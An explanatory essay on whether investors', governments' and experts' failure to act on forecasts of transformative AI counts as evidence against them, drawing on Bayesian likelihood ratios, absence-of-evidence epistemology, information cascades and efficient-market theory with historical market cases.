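# Judging forecasts of transformative technology that informed people have not acted on

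## The question and the terms it needs

A forecast of transformative technology is a prediction that some invention will soon change human life about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most such forecasts today concern artificial intelligence. Pension fund managers who expected the world economy to double every three years would want a different portfolio from managers who expected doubling to take twenty-five, and finance ministry officials would want a different budget. These people can pay for good advice and stand to lose a great deal if they misjudge the future. Yet for most of the time that researchers have been forecasting transformative AI, long-term investors and governments carried on much as before, and some observers take this as a reason to doubt the forecasts.

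The economics researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave this argument its best-known form in early 2023, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose readers follow AI forecasts closely. If investors expected AI to make everybody rich, or to kill everybody, within a few decades, long-term interest rates would be high. Rates were low, so either such AI is a long way off or the financial markets have made an enormous mistake. The three leaned towards the first explanation.

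Interest rates are only one place to look. In a general form that covers experts and governments as well as investors, the argument runs:

1. Evidence that the technology is near already exists.
2. Informed actors have seen this evidence.
3. If the forecast were right, they would gain by acting on it now.
4. They are able to act.
5. They have not acted.
6. So the forecast is probably wrong.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If the evidence is available only inside a few laboratories, outside investors' calm shows only that they have not seen it. If they have seen it but cannot act on it, or would gain nothing by acting, they would do nothing whether the forecast was right or wrong, so their inaction is no evidence about the forecast. Even if all five premises hold, the inference is probabilistic, because informed people sometimes judge badly. How much inaction should lower one's estimate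 of the forecast's probability depends on how much more likely inaction is if the forecast is false than if it is true.

### What counts as a transformative forecast

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, which was preparing in 2016 to make risks from AI a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. By his more detailed tests, a system would very likely qualify if it could do, without help, everything that human scientists do in developing some other world-changing technology. It would also qualify if it could do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, at roughly the cost of human workers. Surveillance or autonomous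 weapons would qualify too if they became advanced enough to drive a change of that size. A system need not match people at every intellectual task, which is the common meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI). One that could only read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments would qualify if it sped up science enough.

That is a very high bar, and Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it is much higher than what people usually mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution". A forecast that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth does not meet it, though most finance ministers would welcome the extra growth. A company that buys AI tools for its call centre has shown only that it expects cheaper calls.

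The numerical threshold used in most of the economic literature comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), in which Davidson asked whether gross world product, the total output of all countries, might grow by more than 30% a year at some time before 2100. He called this explosive growth. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. At 30%, it would double every two or three years, according to a companion post, Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Because growth compounds, ten years at 3% leave an economy about a third larger, while ten years at 30% leave it nearly fourteen times as large.

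Davidson's main reason for taking the possibility seriously is a feedback loop. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Around 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, which broke the loop, and growth in the leading economies has stayed roughly constant since. If AI systems could replace human workers and researchers, the loop could resume, because firms could use extra output to build more machines to do that work. Davidson also weighed reasons for doubt. Growth of 30% is far above anything on record, research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, and a few tasks that nobody can automate might hold up the rest. He concluded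 that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) turned their forum post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, which splits the definition of transformative AI in two. Aligned transformative AI, meaning AI that pursues goals matching human values, is technology that pushes world growth above 30% a year. Unaligned AI is technology that causes human extinction. They offered the 30% figure as a rough approximation, and it should not be read as a sharp threshold. The figure is useful because it gives the forecast definite consequences for savers and borrowers, which "AI will change everything" does not.

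A forecast also needs a date. AI timelines are probability estimates of when AI of a stated ability will arrive. When an AI system will be built is a separate question from what it could do to the economy. A person can expect human-level AI in ten years and still doubt that it would raise growth to anywhere near 30%. That person would have little reason to change their portfolio in the way Chow and his co-authors describe.

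Much of this draws on the older and stronger idea of a technological singularity, a supposed point at which technical progress feeds on itself and becomes too fast to predict. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam remembered John von Neumann talking in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, though von Neumann seems to have meant technical progress in general. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) tied the word to superhuman intelligence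 and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

Kurzweil's opening chapter, published online as The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, includes a parable about a man who wants to keep his lake clear of lily pads, which double in number every few days. He watches for months, sees the pads covering less than 1% of the water, and goes on holiday. When he returns a few weeks later, the pads have covered the lake and the fish are dead, because seven doublings multiply the pads by 128. The owner had access to the evidence and a stake in reading it correctly, but he did nothing and the pads still spread. The parable only partly answers the argument from inaction, because the owner never does the multiplication, whereas bond investors work with compound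 growth every day. It shows that an informed person can miss an exponential trend, but not how often thousands of informed people with money at stake would all miss the same one.

### Informed actors, and what acting would look like

An informed actor is a person or body with both access to the relevant evidence and a stake in judging it correctly. For example, a mechanic is an informed actor if he has looked under the bonnet of a used car and is thinking of buying it for himself. A passer-by who sees only the paintwork lacks access, and a mechanic who inspects the car as a favour to a stranger has little stake. With AI, people often meet only one of these conditions. A researcher at an AI company may know what the next model can do but have no money to invest, while the manager of a large bond fund has billions whose value depends on long-run growth but may never have read a paper on machine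 learning.

Acting on a forecast means doing anything differently because of it, such as trading, saving or spending, or changing a policy or career. Chow and colleagues recommend two actions to anyone who is sure that AI timelines are short. One is to bet against long-dated government bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. They mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written publicly about doing this. The other is to borrow. If you think there is an even chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and a bank will lend to you at 0%, you can borrow $10 now and expect to repay only $5 on average, because there is an even chance that nobody will be alive to collect the debt.

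Other believers might save instead. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, built a model in which automation moves income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of that control depends on its wealth at the time of the invention. This gives households a reason to build wealth before then. The same forecast can therefore lead one believer to borrow and another to save, so an observer has to decide which action to look for before saying that people "have not acted".

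The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a savings account pays 5% a year and you expect prices to rise by 3%, you can expect your money to buy about 2% more after a year, so the real rate is about 2%. The real rate matters here because people who expect transformative technology to make them far richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save. In the simplest models, lenders then ask for a higher rate.

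Expected inflation is hard to measure, so Chow and his co-authors prefer to use inflation-linked bonds. These are government bonds whose payments rise with prices; the American ones are called TIPS. If you lend a government $100 for a year on such a bond at 1.5% and prices rise by 4%, you get back about $105.56, which buys 1.5% more than your $100 did. The yield, which is the return a buyer earns at the current price, is therefore an almost direct measure of the real interest rate. It is imperfect because some of these bonds are hard to sell quickly and investors want compensation for risk.

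The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can expect to beat them consistently. Shoppers apply similar reasoning to supermarket queues. If one queue were plainly faster, people would already have moved to it, so a newcomer gains little by looking for one. Chow and his co-authors remark that the current price is almost certainly wrong, and that the hypothesis is only that nobody knows in which direction. The hypothesis is attractive for the argument from inaction because an observer need not interview every investor. If a modest number of rich and well-informed traders believed the forecast, their trades should already have moved the price.

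### What inaction could mean

Three families on a flood plain might all lack flood insurance for different reasons. The first has studied the flood maps and concluded that the river will not reach their house. The second has never looked at a map. The third expects a flood but cannot afford the premium. Only the first family's choice is evidence about the flood risk, but someone who knows only that the houses are uninsured cannot tell the three apart. Those who cite informed people's inaction as evidence against a forecast often treat every case like the first.

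The argument depends on reading inaction as disbelief, but disbelief comes in degrees. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. That meant it could still be quite unlikely, but his organisation made the risks a major priority because the stakes were so large. People can act on a forecast they think will probably fail, so someone who does nothing may not think the probability is near zero. A fund manager with less at stake, or with clients who will judge her next quarter, might accept Karnofsky's 10% and change nothing.

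Failure to consider the forecast is harder to spot, because people who have never thought about a question will still answer it. In the most comprehensive recent survey Davidson could find of expert opinion on growth up to 2100, every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. This doesn't show that the experts had considered explosive growth and rejected it. The organisers never asked about it directly, and they showed the experts growth figures only for 1900 to 2000, with nothing about the acceleration over earlier centuries or about advanced AI. The experts rated their own expertise on the question at about 6 out of 10. Davidson suspected that they might have given higher probabilities of explosive growth if they had seen the missing material, though he may be wrong.

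Some people believe a forecast but have no reason or no means to act on it. A trader who bets on rising interest rates can be right about AI and still go bankrupt if rates fall for a few years before they rise. The bet also wouldn't pay if unaligned AI killed everybody overnight, before other investors had noticed anything. Borrowing to spend now avoids that second problem, as Chow and his co-authors point out, but only for people who can get a loan. Rivalry keeps governments from acting. Vinge argued that even if every government understood the danger and lived "in deadly fear of it", work would continue, because each advance in automation brings such a large military and economic advantage that a state which held back would only let others get there first. If he is right, ministers' failure to stop the technology is very little evidence of what they expect from it.

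At the end of 2026, the premise that informed actors have not acted is in dispute. The large American technology companies are spending so heavily on AI that some economists infer high expected growth from it. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, revised in July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading laboratories released major models. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around those dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously. However, the simplest theory predicts that yields would rise if investors expected rapid growth or feared extinction, and the two economists list several rival explanations that their data cannot separate. In one recent model, whose abstract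 appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate drops to near zero while growth climbs from 2% to 11%. In that case, low rates would not be a sign of disbelief. In an interview recorded in March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates.

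## How much inaction should lower a forecast's probability

You can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much inaction should count against a forecast. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 30% chance, for example, is odds of 3 to 7. When you observe something new, you multiply your old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

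Suppose you walk past a friend's house one evening and see that the windows are dark. Before you looked, you thought she was equally likely to be in or out. The windows are dark 10% of the time when she is in and 80% of the time when she is out. The likelihood ratio for her being in is therefore one eighth, so the odds that she is in fall from 1:1 to 1:8, a probability of about 11%. But if she spends her evenings in a back room that you can't see from the street, the windows would be dark about as often whether she was in or out, and you would learn almost nothing from them.

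### The chain from evidence to action

We can apply the rule to inaction by assigning a probability to each step required to get from evidence to action. Let e₁ be the probability that persuasive evidence exists now if the forecast is true, and e₀ the same probability if the forecast is false. e₀ is above zero because an impressive demonstration can mislead and a steady trend can stop. Let L be the probability that, once the evidence exists, the actors look at it, believe it, stand to gain by acting and are able to act where an observer can see.

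If the forecast is true, the actors act with probability e₁L, so they do nothing with probability 1 − e₁L. The same reasoning for a false forecast gives 1 − e₀L. Therefore:

likelihood ratio of inaction = (1 − e₁L) / (1 − e₀L)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The forecast starts at 30%, your estimate before considering anybody's behaviour, with e₁ = 0.9 and e₀ = 0.1. The table gives each of the four links in L the same probability and multiplies the four together.

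| Probability of each link | L | Likelihood ratio of inaction | Forecast falls from 30% to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 29% |

If each of the four links is 90% likely, inaction roughly halves the probability of the forecast. Most of that effect is gone if each link is 70% likely, which many people would call fairly reliable. The forecast then loses only four percentage points. At 50% each, inaction barely matters, because the actors would have had only a one in sixteen chance of responding to good evidence.

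A single weak link can keep inaction from lowering a forecast's probability much. If the actors have only a one-in-five chance of being able to act, perhaps because traders can't afford to hold a losing bet for years, the probability falls only to about 27%, even if the other three links are each at 0.9.

The date of the forecast also matters because it affects e₁, the probability that persuasive evidence has already appeared. Such evidence has probably appeared for a technology due next year, but may not have for one due in twenty years. If e₁ is 0.3 instead of 0.9 and the other four links stay at 0.9, inaction lowers the forecast's probability to about 27% instead of 16%. Investors' inaction is therefore stronger evidence against a forecast of imminent change than against a forecast of change in the 2040s.

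The formula makes one large simplification by using the same L whether the forecast is true or false. Good judges would probably believe sound evidence more often than misleading evidence, so their inaction should lower the forecast's probability somewhat more than the formula does.

### Why action can tell an observer more

Suppose instead that the actors do act, and that only belief in the forecast could have led them to. The likelihood ratio is then e₁L/(e₀L) = e₁/e₀ = 9, which raises the forecast's probability from 30% to about 79%. The result is the same whether each link had a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, because the actors could not have acted unless every link held. If they don't act, we learn only that something in the chain failed, possibly something unrelated to the forecast, such as a fund's rules.

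Seeing action raises the forecast by 49 points, while seeing none lowers it by only one, because you are much less likely to see action than not. With each link at 0.5, the chance of seeing any action is about 2%. A 2% chance of rising to 79% balances a 98% chance of slipping to just under 29%, so on average the forecast stays where it started.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that the economics site Econlib quotes approvingly, explains that a claim's probability before you look for evidence is a weighted average of its probability if you find the evidence and its probability if you don't. If one is higher than the starting probability, the other must be lower. Someone who would take a wave of bets on AI as support for short timelines must therefore count the lack of such bets against them, though perhaps by very little.

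Action is much weaker evidence for a forecast when the actors might have had other motives. A company can build a data centre because it expects good sales of chatbots, and a trader can bet against long-dated government bonds because she is worried about deficits. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the actors would do the same thing for such reasons, whether or not the forecast is true. With the links at 0.9, seeing the action then raises the forecast's probability to about 39% instead of 79%. With the links at 0.5, it rises only to about 31%, so L matters again.

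Other motives for acting don't change the likelihood ratio of inaction if they are equally common whether the forecast is true or false. They then make inaction less likely by the same proportion in both cases, so inaction is just as informative as it would be without them.

### When silence is worth trusting

People often reason from inaction when they hear a rumour. In *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, Bayruns García describes Victoria, an office worker in Manhattan who overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses the claim, reasoning that if it were true she would have heard about it from the newspapers. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg gave a 2011 chapter this reasoning as its title, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. In his book *Relying on Others* (2010), he gave five conditions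 that together make such a belief reliable enough to count as knowledge if it is true, leaving aside cases of mere luck. Each condition has a counterpart in the chain above.

- **Source existence.** Some person or organisation is disposed to report on matters of this kind. For AI, there have to be investors or officials who follow the subject, or nobody will look at the evidence.
- **Reliable coverage.** The source reliably uncovers such facts and publicises them. An informed actor does the equivalent by looking at good evidence, believing it and acting on it visibly.
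- **Sufficient interval.** Enough time has passed for the source to find out and report. Victoria might expect news of a war within an hour. Evidence about AI may not exist yet, which lowers e₁, and a ministry that has the evidence may take years to change its budget.
- **Silence.** The person has come across no such report. This corresponds to the observed inaction itself.
- **Receptivity.** The person would come across the report if there were one. Victoria needs a working internet connection, and an observer of investors needs to be able to see their trades.

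Goldberg's list has no condition about gain, and newspapers hardly need one, since publishing news is their business. A fund manager has no duty to share her views on AI, so outsiders learn them only if she can profit from them and trades accordingly. Drawing conclusions from markets therefore requires one more condition than drawing them from newspapers.

A source can meet all these conditions on one subject and fail them on another. Bayruns García describes Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s, who hears that the police regularly stop Black drivers in his neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. He rejects the claim because the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. The claim is true, but racial injustice has kept the news from reaching him. Jim might have been right to trust the same newspaper's silence about a sports team moving to another city. Likewise, bond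 traders could respond within seconds to surprising inflation figures and still be poor judges of a paper on machine learning. An observer relying on their silence about AI needs some reason to think they are reliable on that subject.

Pedersen and Kallestrup, in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (2013), agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that evidence must also spread beyond the source that first picks it up. A national news agency, for example, depends on a global one, which depends on its reporters in the field. If the most persuasive evidence about AI stays among the employees of a few laboratories, the silence of everyone else should lower a forecast's probability only a little.

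Where coverage is good enough, though, Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that if we don't have enough evidence to justify believing a claim, that lack is itself enough evidence to justify disbelieving it. They think Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, was probably wrong to tell critics of the Iraq war that the absence of evidence of weapons of mass destruction was not evidence of their absence.

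Elliott Sober used likelihoods to examine the same slogan in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). His main example is a fossil with features intermediate between two living species. If finding such a fossil would support the claim that the species share an ancestor, failing to find one must count against it, but perhaps only slightly, because few animals leave fossils that are ever found.

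Sober's fossil case fits the formula. Suppose that intermediate animals certainly lived if the species share an ancestor, and had a 50% chance of living if they don't, so e₁ is 1 and e₀ is 0.5. If there is a 1% chance that such animals leave a fossil which somebody finds, L is 0.01. Finding a fossil then doubles the odds of a shared ancestor, while finding none multiplies them by 0.995. Sober and Goldberg are compatible because L is close to 1 under Goldberg's conditions and close to zero for fossils. The argument from inaction requires informed actors to be more like newspapers reporting a war, where L is high, than like animals leaving fossils, where L is low.

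Somebody might also argue from experts' silence, saying that if there were a good case for explosive growth, economists would have dealt with it by now. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, defends this kind of reasoning against the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, who holds that the public can't trust experts unless they answer even bad objections. Levy replies that a layperson who can't judge the objections can't judge the answers either. But she can reasonably believe that experts would have answered a good objection. To do so, she must be justified in thinking that they would address any objection worth addressing, that they would change their minds if it were good enough, and that she would hear about the change.

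Levy limits this argument to broad claims that matter to public policy. You can't use it to dismiss a video's claim that volcanologists have misdated the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, because newspapers might never report a revised date. Transformative AI meets Levy's condition, since it would certainly make the news if most economists came to expect explosive growth. The weaker assumption is that economists would have addressed the case for explosive growth. In the long-run growth survey that Davidson examined, the organisers never asked the experts about it directly.

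### Counting the same inaction too often

Suppose twenty pension funds have done nothing about AI, and each link is 0.7 for each fund. According to the table, one fund's inaction has a likelihood ratio of 0.80. Applying this ratio twenty times lowers the forecast from 30% to about half a percent. But if nineteen of the funds copied the first, their inaction adds no evidence, and the forecast should fall only to 26%.

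Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how sensible people can end up copying one another like this. In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each person has a private clue that is right more often than not, and can see earlier people's choices but not their clues.

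1. The first person has only her own clue, so she follows it. Everyone else can work out what it was.
2. The second person does the same as the first if his clue agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose both of them decline. A third person whose clue favours adopting sees that it only cancels the first person's clue. The second person's refusal is still some evidence against adopting, so she declines in spite of her clue.
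4. The fourth person realises that the third would have declined whatever her clue was, and so learns nothing from her refusal. He is in the position she was in and declines too, as does everyone after him.

This is an information cascade. If the first two people make different choices, the third is in the same position as the first, but sooner or later two in a row will agree. When each clue is right 60% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 37% of the time. A person alone would be wrong 40% of the time, so a crowd of a thousand is barely more accurate than one person. Cascades are also fragile, because everybody can see that the crowd's behaviour rests on one or two clues, and a modest piece of public news can reverse it.

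The basic cascade model keeps the cost of adopting fixed. In a market, the price moves as people buy and sell, which gives someone with contrary information a reason to act on it. Cascades are therefore a more natural explanation for why pension boards follow other boards, or why ministries wait for other ministries, than for the price of a heavily traded bond.

Multiplying the twenty funds' ratios would be a mistake even if each fund had made up its own mind, because they all depend on the same persuasive evidence. If that evidence doesn't exist yet, none of them will act. Allowing for this, their inaction lowers the forecast to about 5%, whereas multiplying the ratios would lower it to half a percent. Adding more funds hardly lowers it further, because with e₁ at 0.9, even a true forecast has a one in ten chance of lacking persuasive evidence today. Similarly, experts who have never copied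 one another can all be wrong because they have read the same papers.

You can also count one actor's inaction twice. Suppose you lower your forecast from 30% to 16% because investors are calm. If a colleague then asks how you can believe even 16% when investors are so calm, and you multiply the odds by 0.44 again, you arrive at 8% without having learned anything new. This mistake is easy to make with someone else's forecast, since they may have looked at interest rates before choosing 30%. The safest approach is to ask what the figure would have been without any knowledge of how investors behaved, though few people can answer that with much confidence. Without that answer, only changes in investors' behaviour since the forecaster chose the figure should move it.

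The same problem affects people who have studied the evidence themselves. In the formula, inaction matters because it suggests that persuasive evidence may not exist. If you have already read everything the investors could have read, you know whether it exists, so you learn nothing about that from their inaction. Their inaction should change your mind only if you think they would recognize misleading evidence more often than you would.

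### Actors who never looked

If a fund manager has never considered transformative AI, L is zero and the likelihood ratio is 1, so her inaction shouldn't change the forecast. An observer usually has to guess how likely it is that a given actor has considered it. If that probability is 0.1 and the other three links are each 0.9, the forecast falls only from 30% to about 29%.

Even a large, respected institution may not have considered the forecast. A central bank may employ hundreds of excellent economists, none of whom has had any reason to read about AI timelines. Unlike silence about inflation, which would be remarkable, its silence about an intelligence explosion may only reflect what it asks its staff to study. Observers can sometimes learn whether the bank has examined the subject from research notes, board minutes or answers to legislators' questions. If it has published an analysis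 rejecting rapid AI growth, they know that it considered the possibility and can check whether its reasons are sound.

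## Why market prices are thought to reflect what informed people know

Unlike a central bank's silence, a market price can be informative even when most traders have never looked at the evidence, because a few well-funded traders can move the price. Only some traders need to examine the evidence, believe it and act, which should make L much larger for a market than for any single fund or ministry. Economists have explained how this works and why it can't work perfectly.

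### How knowledge gets into a price

Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that an economy depends largely on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among people who could never report it all to a central planner. In his example, the price of tin rises because a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Manufacturers all over the world then use less tin, without knowing which happened.

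Shares work in a similar way. Suppose a share trades at $50 and an analyst works out that it is worth $60. She buys from the cheapest seller, then the next cheapest, and the price rises. She has a reason to keep buying until it is close to $60. By then anyone can tell from the price that somebody thinks well of the company, though not why.

In 1984 the law professors Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman described four mechanisms that carry information into share prices, in an article that Ferrell (2003), in *If We Understand the Mechanisms, Why Don't We Understand Their Output?*, calls groundbreaking. First, some news reaches everybody at once. Second, some information is public but hard to understand, so professionals have to interpret it. Third, some uninformed traders watch the informed ones, or infer from an odd price movement that somebody has learned something. Fourth, uninformed traders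 make guesses whose errors partly cancel out. Most evidence about AI timelines is of the second kind, because the papers on the subject are free to read but few bond traders could judge them.

Eugene Fama's review *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) divided the efficient market hypothesis into three forms according to the information that prices reflect. In the weak form, prices reflect past prices, so nobody can profit by studying charts. In the semi-strong form they reflect all public information, and in the strong form they reflect private information too. Fama thought the evidence for the first two was good, but he knew of exceptions to the third, since company insiders could profit from what they knew. An argument from prices about transformative AI needs only the semi-strong form if the best evidence is public, but it needs the strong form, which is much harder to defend, if only a few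 laboratories have that evidence.

None of the three versions implies that prices reflect every large event in advance. If traders had known in the summer of 2008 that shares would crash that autumn, they would have sold at once and the crash would have come in the summer. *The Global Financial Crisis and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Ball, 2009) defends the theory against the charge that an efficient market would have predicted the crash, while granting that the theory has major limitations. Similarly, calm prices today would show at most that the evidence now available gives little reason to expect transformative AI.

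### What a test of efficiency tests

You need a theory of what the right price would be to say that a price is wrong, so any test of market efficiency also tests that theory. Fama made this point in 1970, and economists now call it the joint hypothesis problem.

The fall in American share prices after 2000 shows how hard it is to tell whether a market price was wrong. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell from 1,527 in March 2000 to 777 in October 2002. *The Mechanisms of Market Inefficiency* (2003) treats swings of this size as grounds for suspecting that efficient market theory fails in some fundamental way. But in the simplest model of share prices, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth they expect. If the dividend is $2, the required return 7% and expected growth 5%, the share is worth $2/0.02, or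 $100. If investors lower their forecast of long-run growth by two points, to 3%, the share is worth $2/0.04, or $50, half as much. Nobody can observe expected growth directly, so economists can disagree about whether the prices of early 2000 were a bubble or a reasonable guess that turned out badly.

Bond yields raise the same difficulty. Low real interest rates could mean that transformative AI is far off, that investors are mistaken, or that the theory linking AI to interest rates is wrong. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They conclude that it makes little sense to test efficiency as such, and that it is better to ask how fast information spreads into prices. They answer that for most things it spreads pretty fast. However, knowing how fast prices adjust doesn't help an observer who is mistaken about which way they should move.

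The problem almost disappears over very short periods. An ordinary share earns perhaps a tenth of a percent on an average day, whichever theory of returns you use, so normal returns can't explain a fall of 12% in one afternoon. Economists therefore rely heavily on event studies, which measure how prices move around the dates on which news arrives. The best-known examples of market foresight all come from event studies or something close to them.

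### Why prices can't reveal everything

If prices reflected everything anybody knew, a fund that spent millions on research would learn only what it could have read from the price for free. No fund would then do research, so prices could not reflect what the research would have found. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz modeled this puzzle in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980).

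In the model, traders can pay a fixed cost to learn something about what an asset will return. Those who don't pay try to infer it from the price. They can do so only roughly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and they can't tell whether a high price means good news or a shortage. As more traders buy the information, the price reveals more of it and the advantage of buying it shrinks. The process stops when buyers and non-buyers expect to do equally well. If some traders buy the information and some don't, then at that point:

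(variance of the return, given only the price) / (variance of the return, given the information) = e^(2ac)

Here variance measures the remaining uncertainty, c is the cost of the information and a is the traders' aversion to risk. The ratio is above 1 whenever information costs something, so the price never reveals all of it. Traders who do the research recover its cost by trading on the unrevealed part.

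For a trader with typical caution (a relative risk aversion of 3), research that costs 1% of her wealth gives a ratio of about 1.06, and research that costs 10% gives about 1.8. A large bond fund could hire a dozen machine learning researchers for far less than 1% of its assets, so on this model the cost of researching AI should leave only a small error. Chow and colleagues estimate that if long-term real rates should be three percentage points higher, about $1 trillion is at stake in the American government bond market alone. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument can't easily explain why traders would ignore that much money. It would explain more if traders could buy the research papers but not a reliable judgement of what they imply.

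Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey found a different limit in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). They proved that private information alone never leads to a trade when traders start with the same beliefs, are content with their current holdings, and are all rational and aware that the others are too. If a trader in such a market hears something alarming from a friend at an AI laboratory and offers to sell you her thirty-year bonds, her offer can only mean that she has learned something bad about them, so you would refuse. The result is closely related to Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start with the same beliefs can't agree to disagree.

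People do trade bonds in enormous quantities, so some of the conditions must fail. Pension funds buy long bonds because they owe pensions in thirty years, and some investors overrate their own judgement. Informed traders can trade among them without being recognised as informed. Paul Christiano could bet against long-dated government bonds because plenty of people wanted to hold them for reasons unrelated to AI.

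In Milgrom and Stokey's model, prices can move to reflect news even though nobody trades, because buyers and sellers simultaneously revise the prices they would accept. The number of people who have bet on AI is therefore a poor guide to what traders believe, and market prices are a better one.

### The lithium in the hydrogen bomb

Chow and his co-authors support their confidence in markets with two cases in which prices seem to have revealed facts that the public didn't have. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian was working at RAND, a research institute that advised the American military, and wondered what fuel the new hydrogen bomb used. His colleague Herman Kahn refused to tell him. Alchian looked up the producers of the likely metals in a government yearbook, asked a broker for their share prices, and saw that only the Lithium Corporation of America's had risen sharply. He circulated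 a paper that correctly named lithium as the fuel, and the head of RAND made him withdraw it.

The Lithium Corporation's shares rose 461% over the whole of 1954, from $5.125 to $28.75, according to Newhard (2014), who rebuilt the lost study from newspaper archives in *The stock market speaks*. The three other companies in the comparison gained between 61% and 64% that year, in a market that rose 43%. Chow and colleagues take the 461% figure from Newhard but write that lithium producers' shares rose by that much after the announcement of the first hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, while those of other producers stayed flat. The first American hydrogen bomb test was in November 1952 and used liquid deuterium. The test that mattered for lithium was Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954.

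The shares still rose 48% in just over three weeks, from $8.875 on the last trading day before the test to $13.125 on 23 March. They ended the month up 28%, while the Dow Jones index rose 2.3%. Newspapers at first reported only an "atomic device", and the steepest part of the rise followed the news on 14 March that it had been a hydrogen bomb.

There are good reasons to doubt that traders had uncovered a secret. The price had already risen 73% in January and February. On 28 January, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that lithium was the key to a new hydrogen bomb that was simpler, cheaper and easier to transport, so Alchian might have found his answer there. Civilian demand for lithium was also growing quickly, and the company's profit nearly doubled in the first half of the year. Alchian remembered the shares reaching about $13 in December, before the test, but they ended December at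 $5.125. Newhard concludes that his reconstruction confirms Alchian's account. It does confirm that lithium shares stood out, but it can't show whether they rose because of leaked secrets or because of newspaper reports and good business.

### The Challenger disaster

The timing is much clearer in the second case, the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. The news reached traders eight minutes later. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) tracks, minute by minute, the shares of the four large companies that had built or serviced the shuttle. At 11:52 the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, because too many people wanted to sell. Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell fell by between 5% and 9% at their lowest but finished the day 2% to 3% down, while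 Morton Thiokol finished down 11.86%.

The next day's *New York Times* reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which Martin Marietta had made. Two weeks later the physicist Richard Feynman showed in public that the seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters lost their resilience in the cold, and in June a presidential commission named the seals as the cause. The size of the fall also looks sensible in hindsight. Morton Thiokol lost about $200 million in value, close to Maloney and Mulherin's rough total for its later legal settlements, a $10 million forfeit to NASA, and the profits it gave up on repair work and a future contract.

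One objection is that Morton Thiokol simply had more to lose from any interruption to the shuttle programme. Information Transfer Economics' *Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016) raises it. James Surowiecki, who had popularized the story, conceded in a comment on Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005) that greater dependence might explain part of the gap. NASA provided 18% of Morton Thiokol's sales and between 9% and 12% of the others'. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this difference would explain a fall of about 4.5%, but the actual fall was much larger. Their calculation assumes that all NASA work was about equally valuable to each company, which may not be true.

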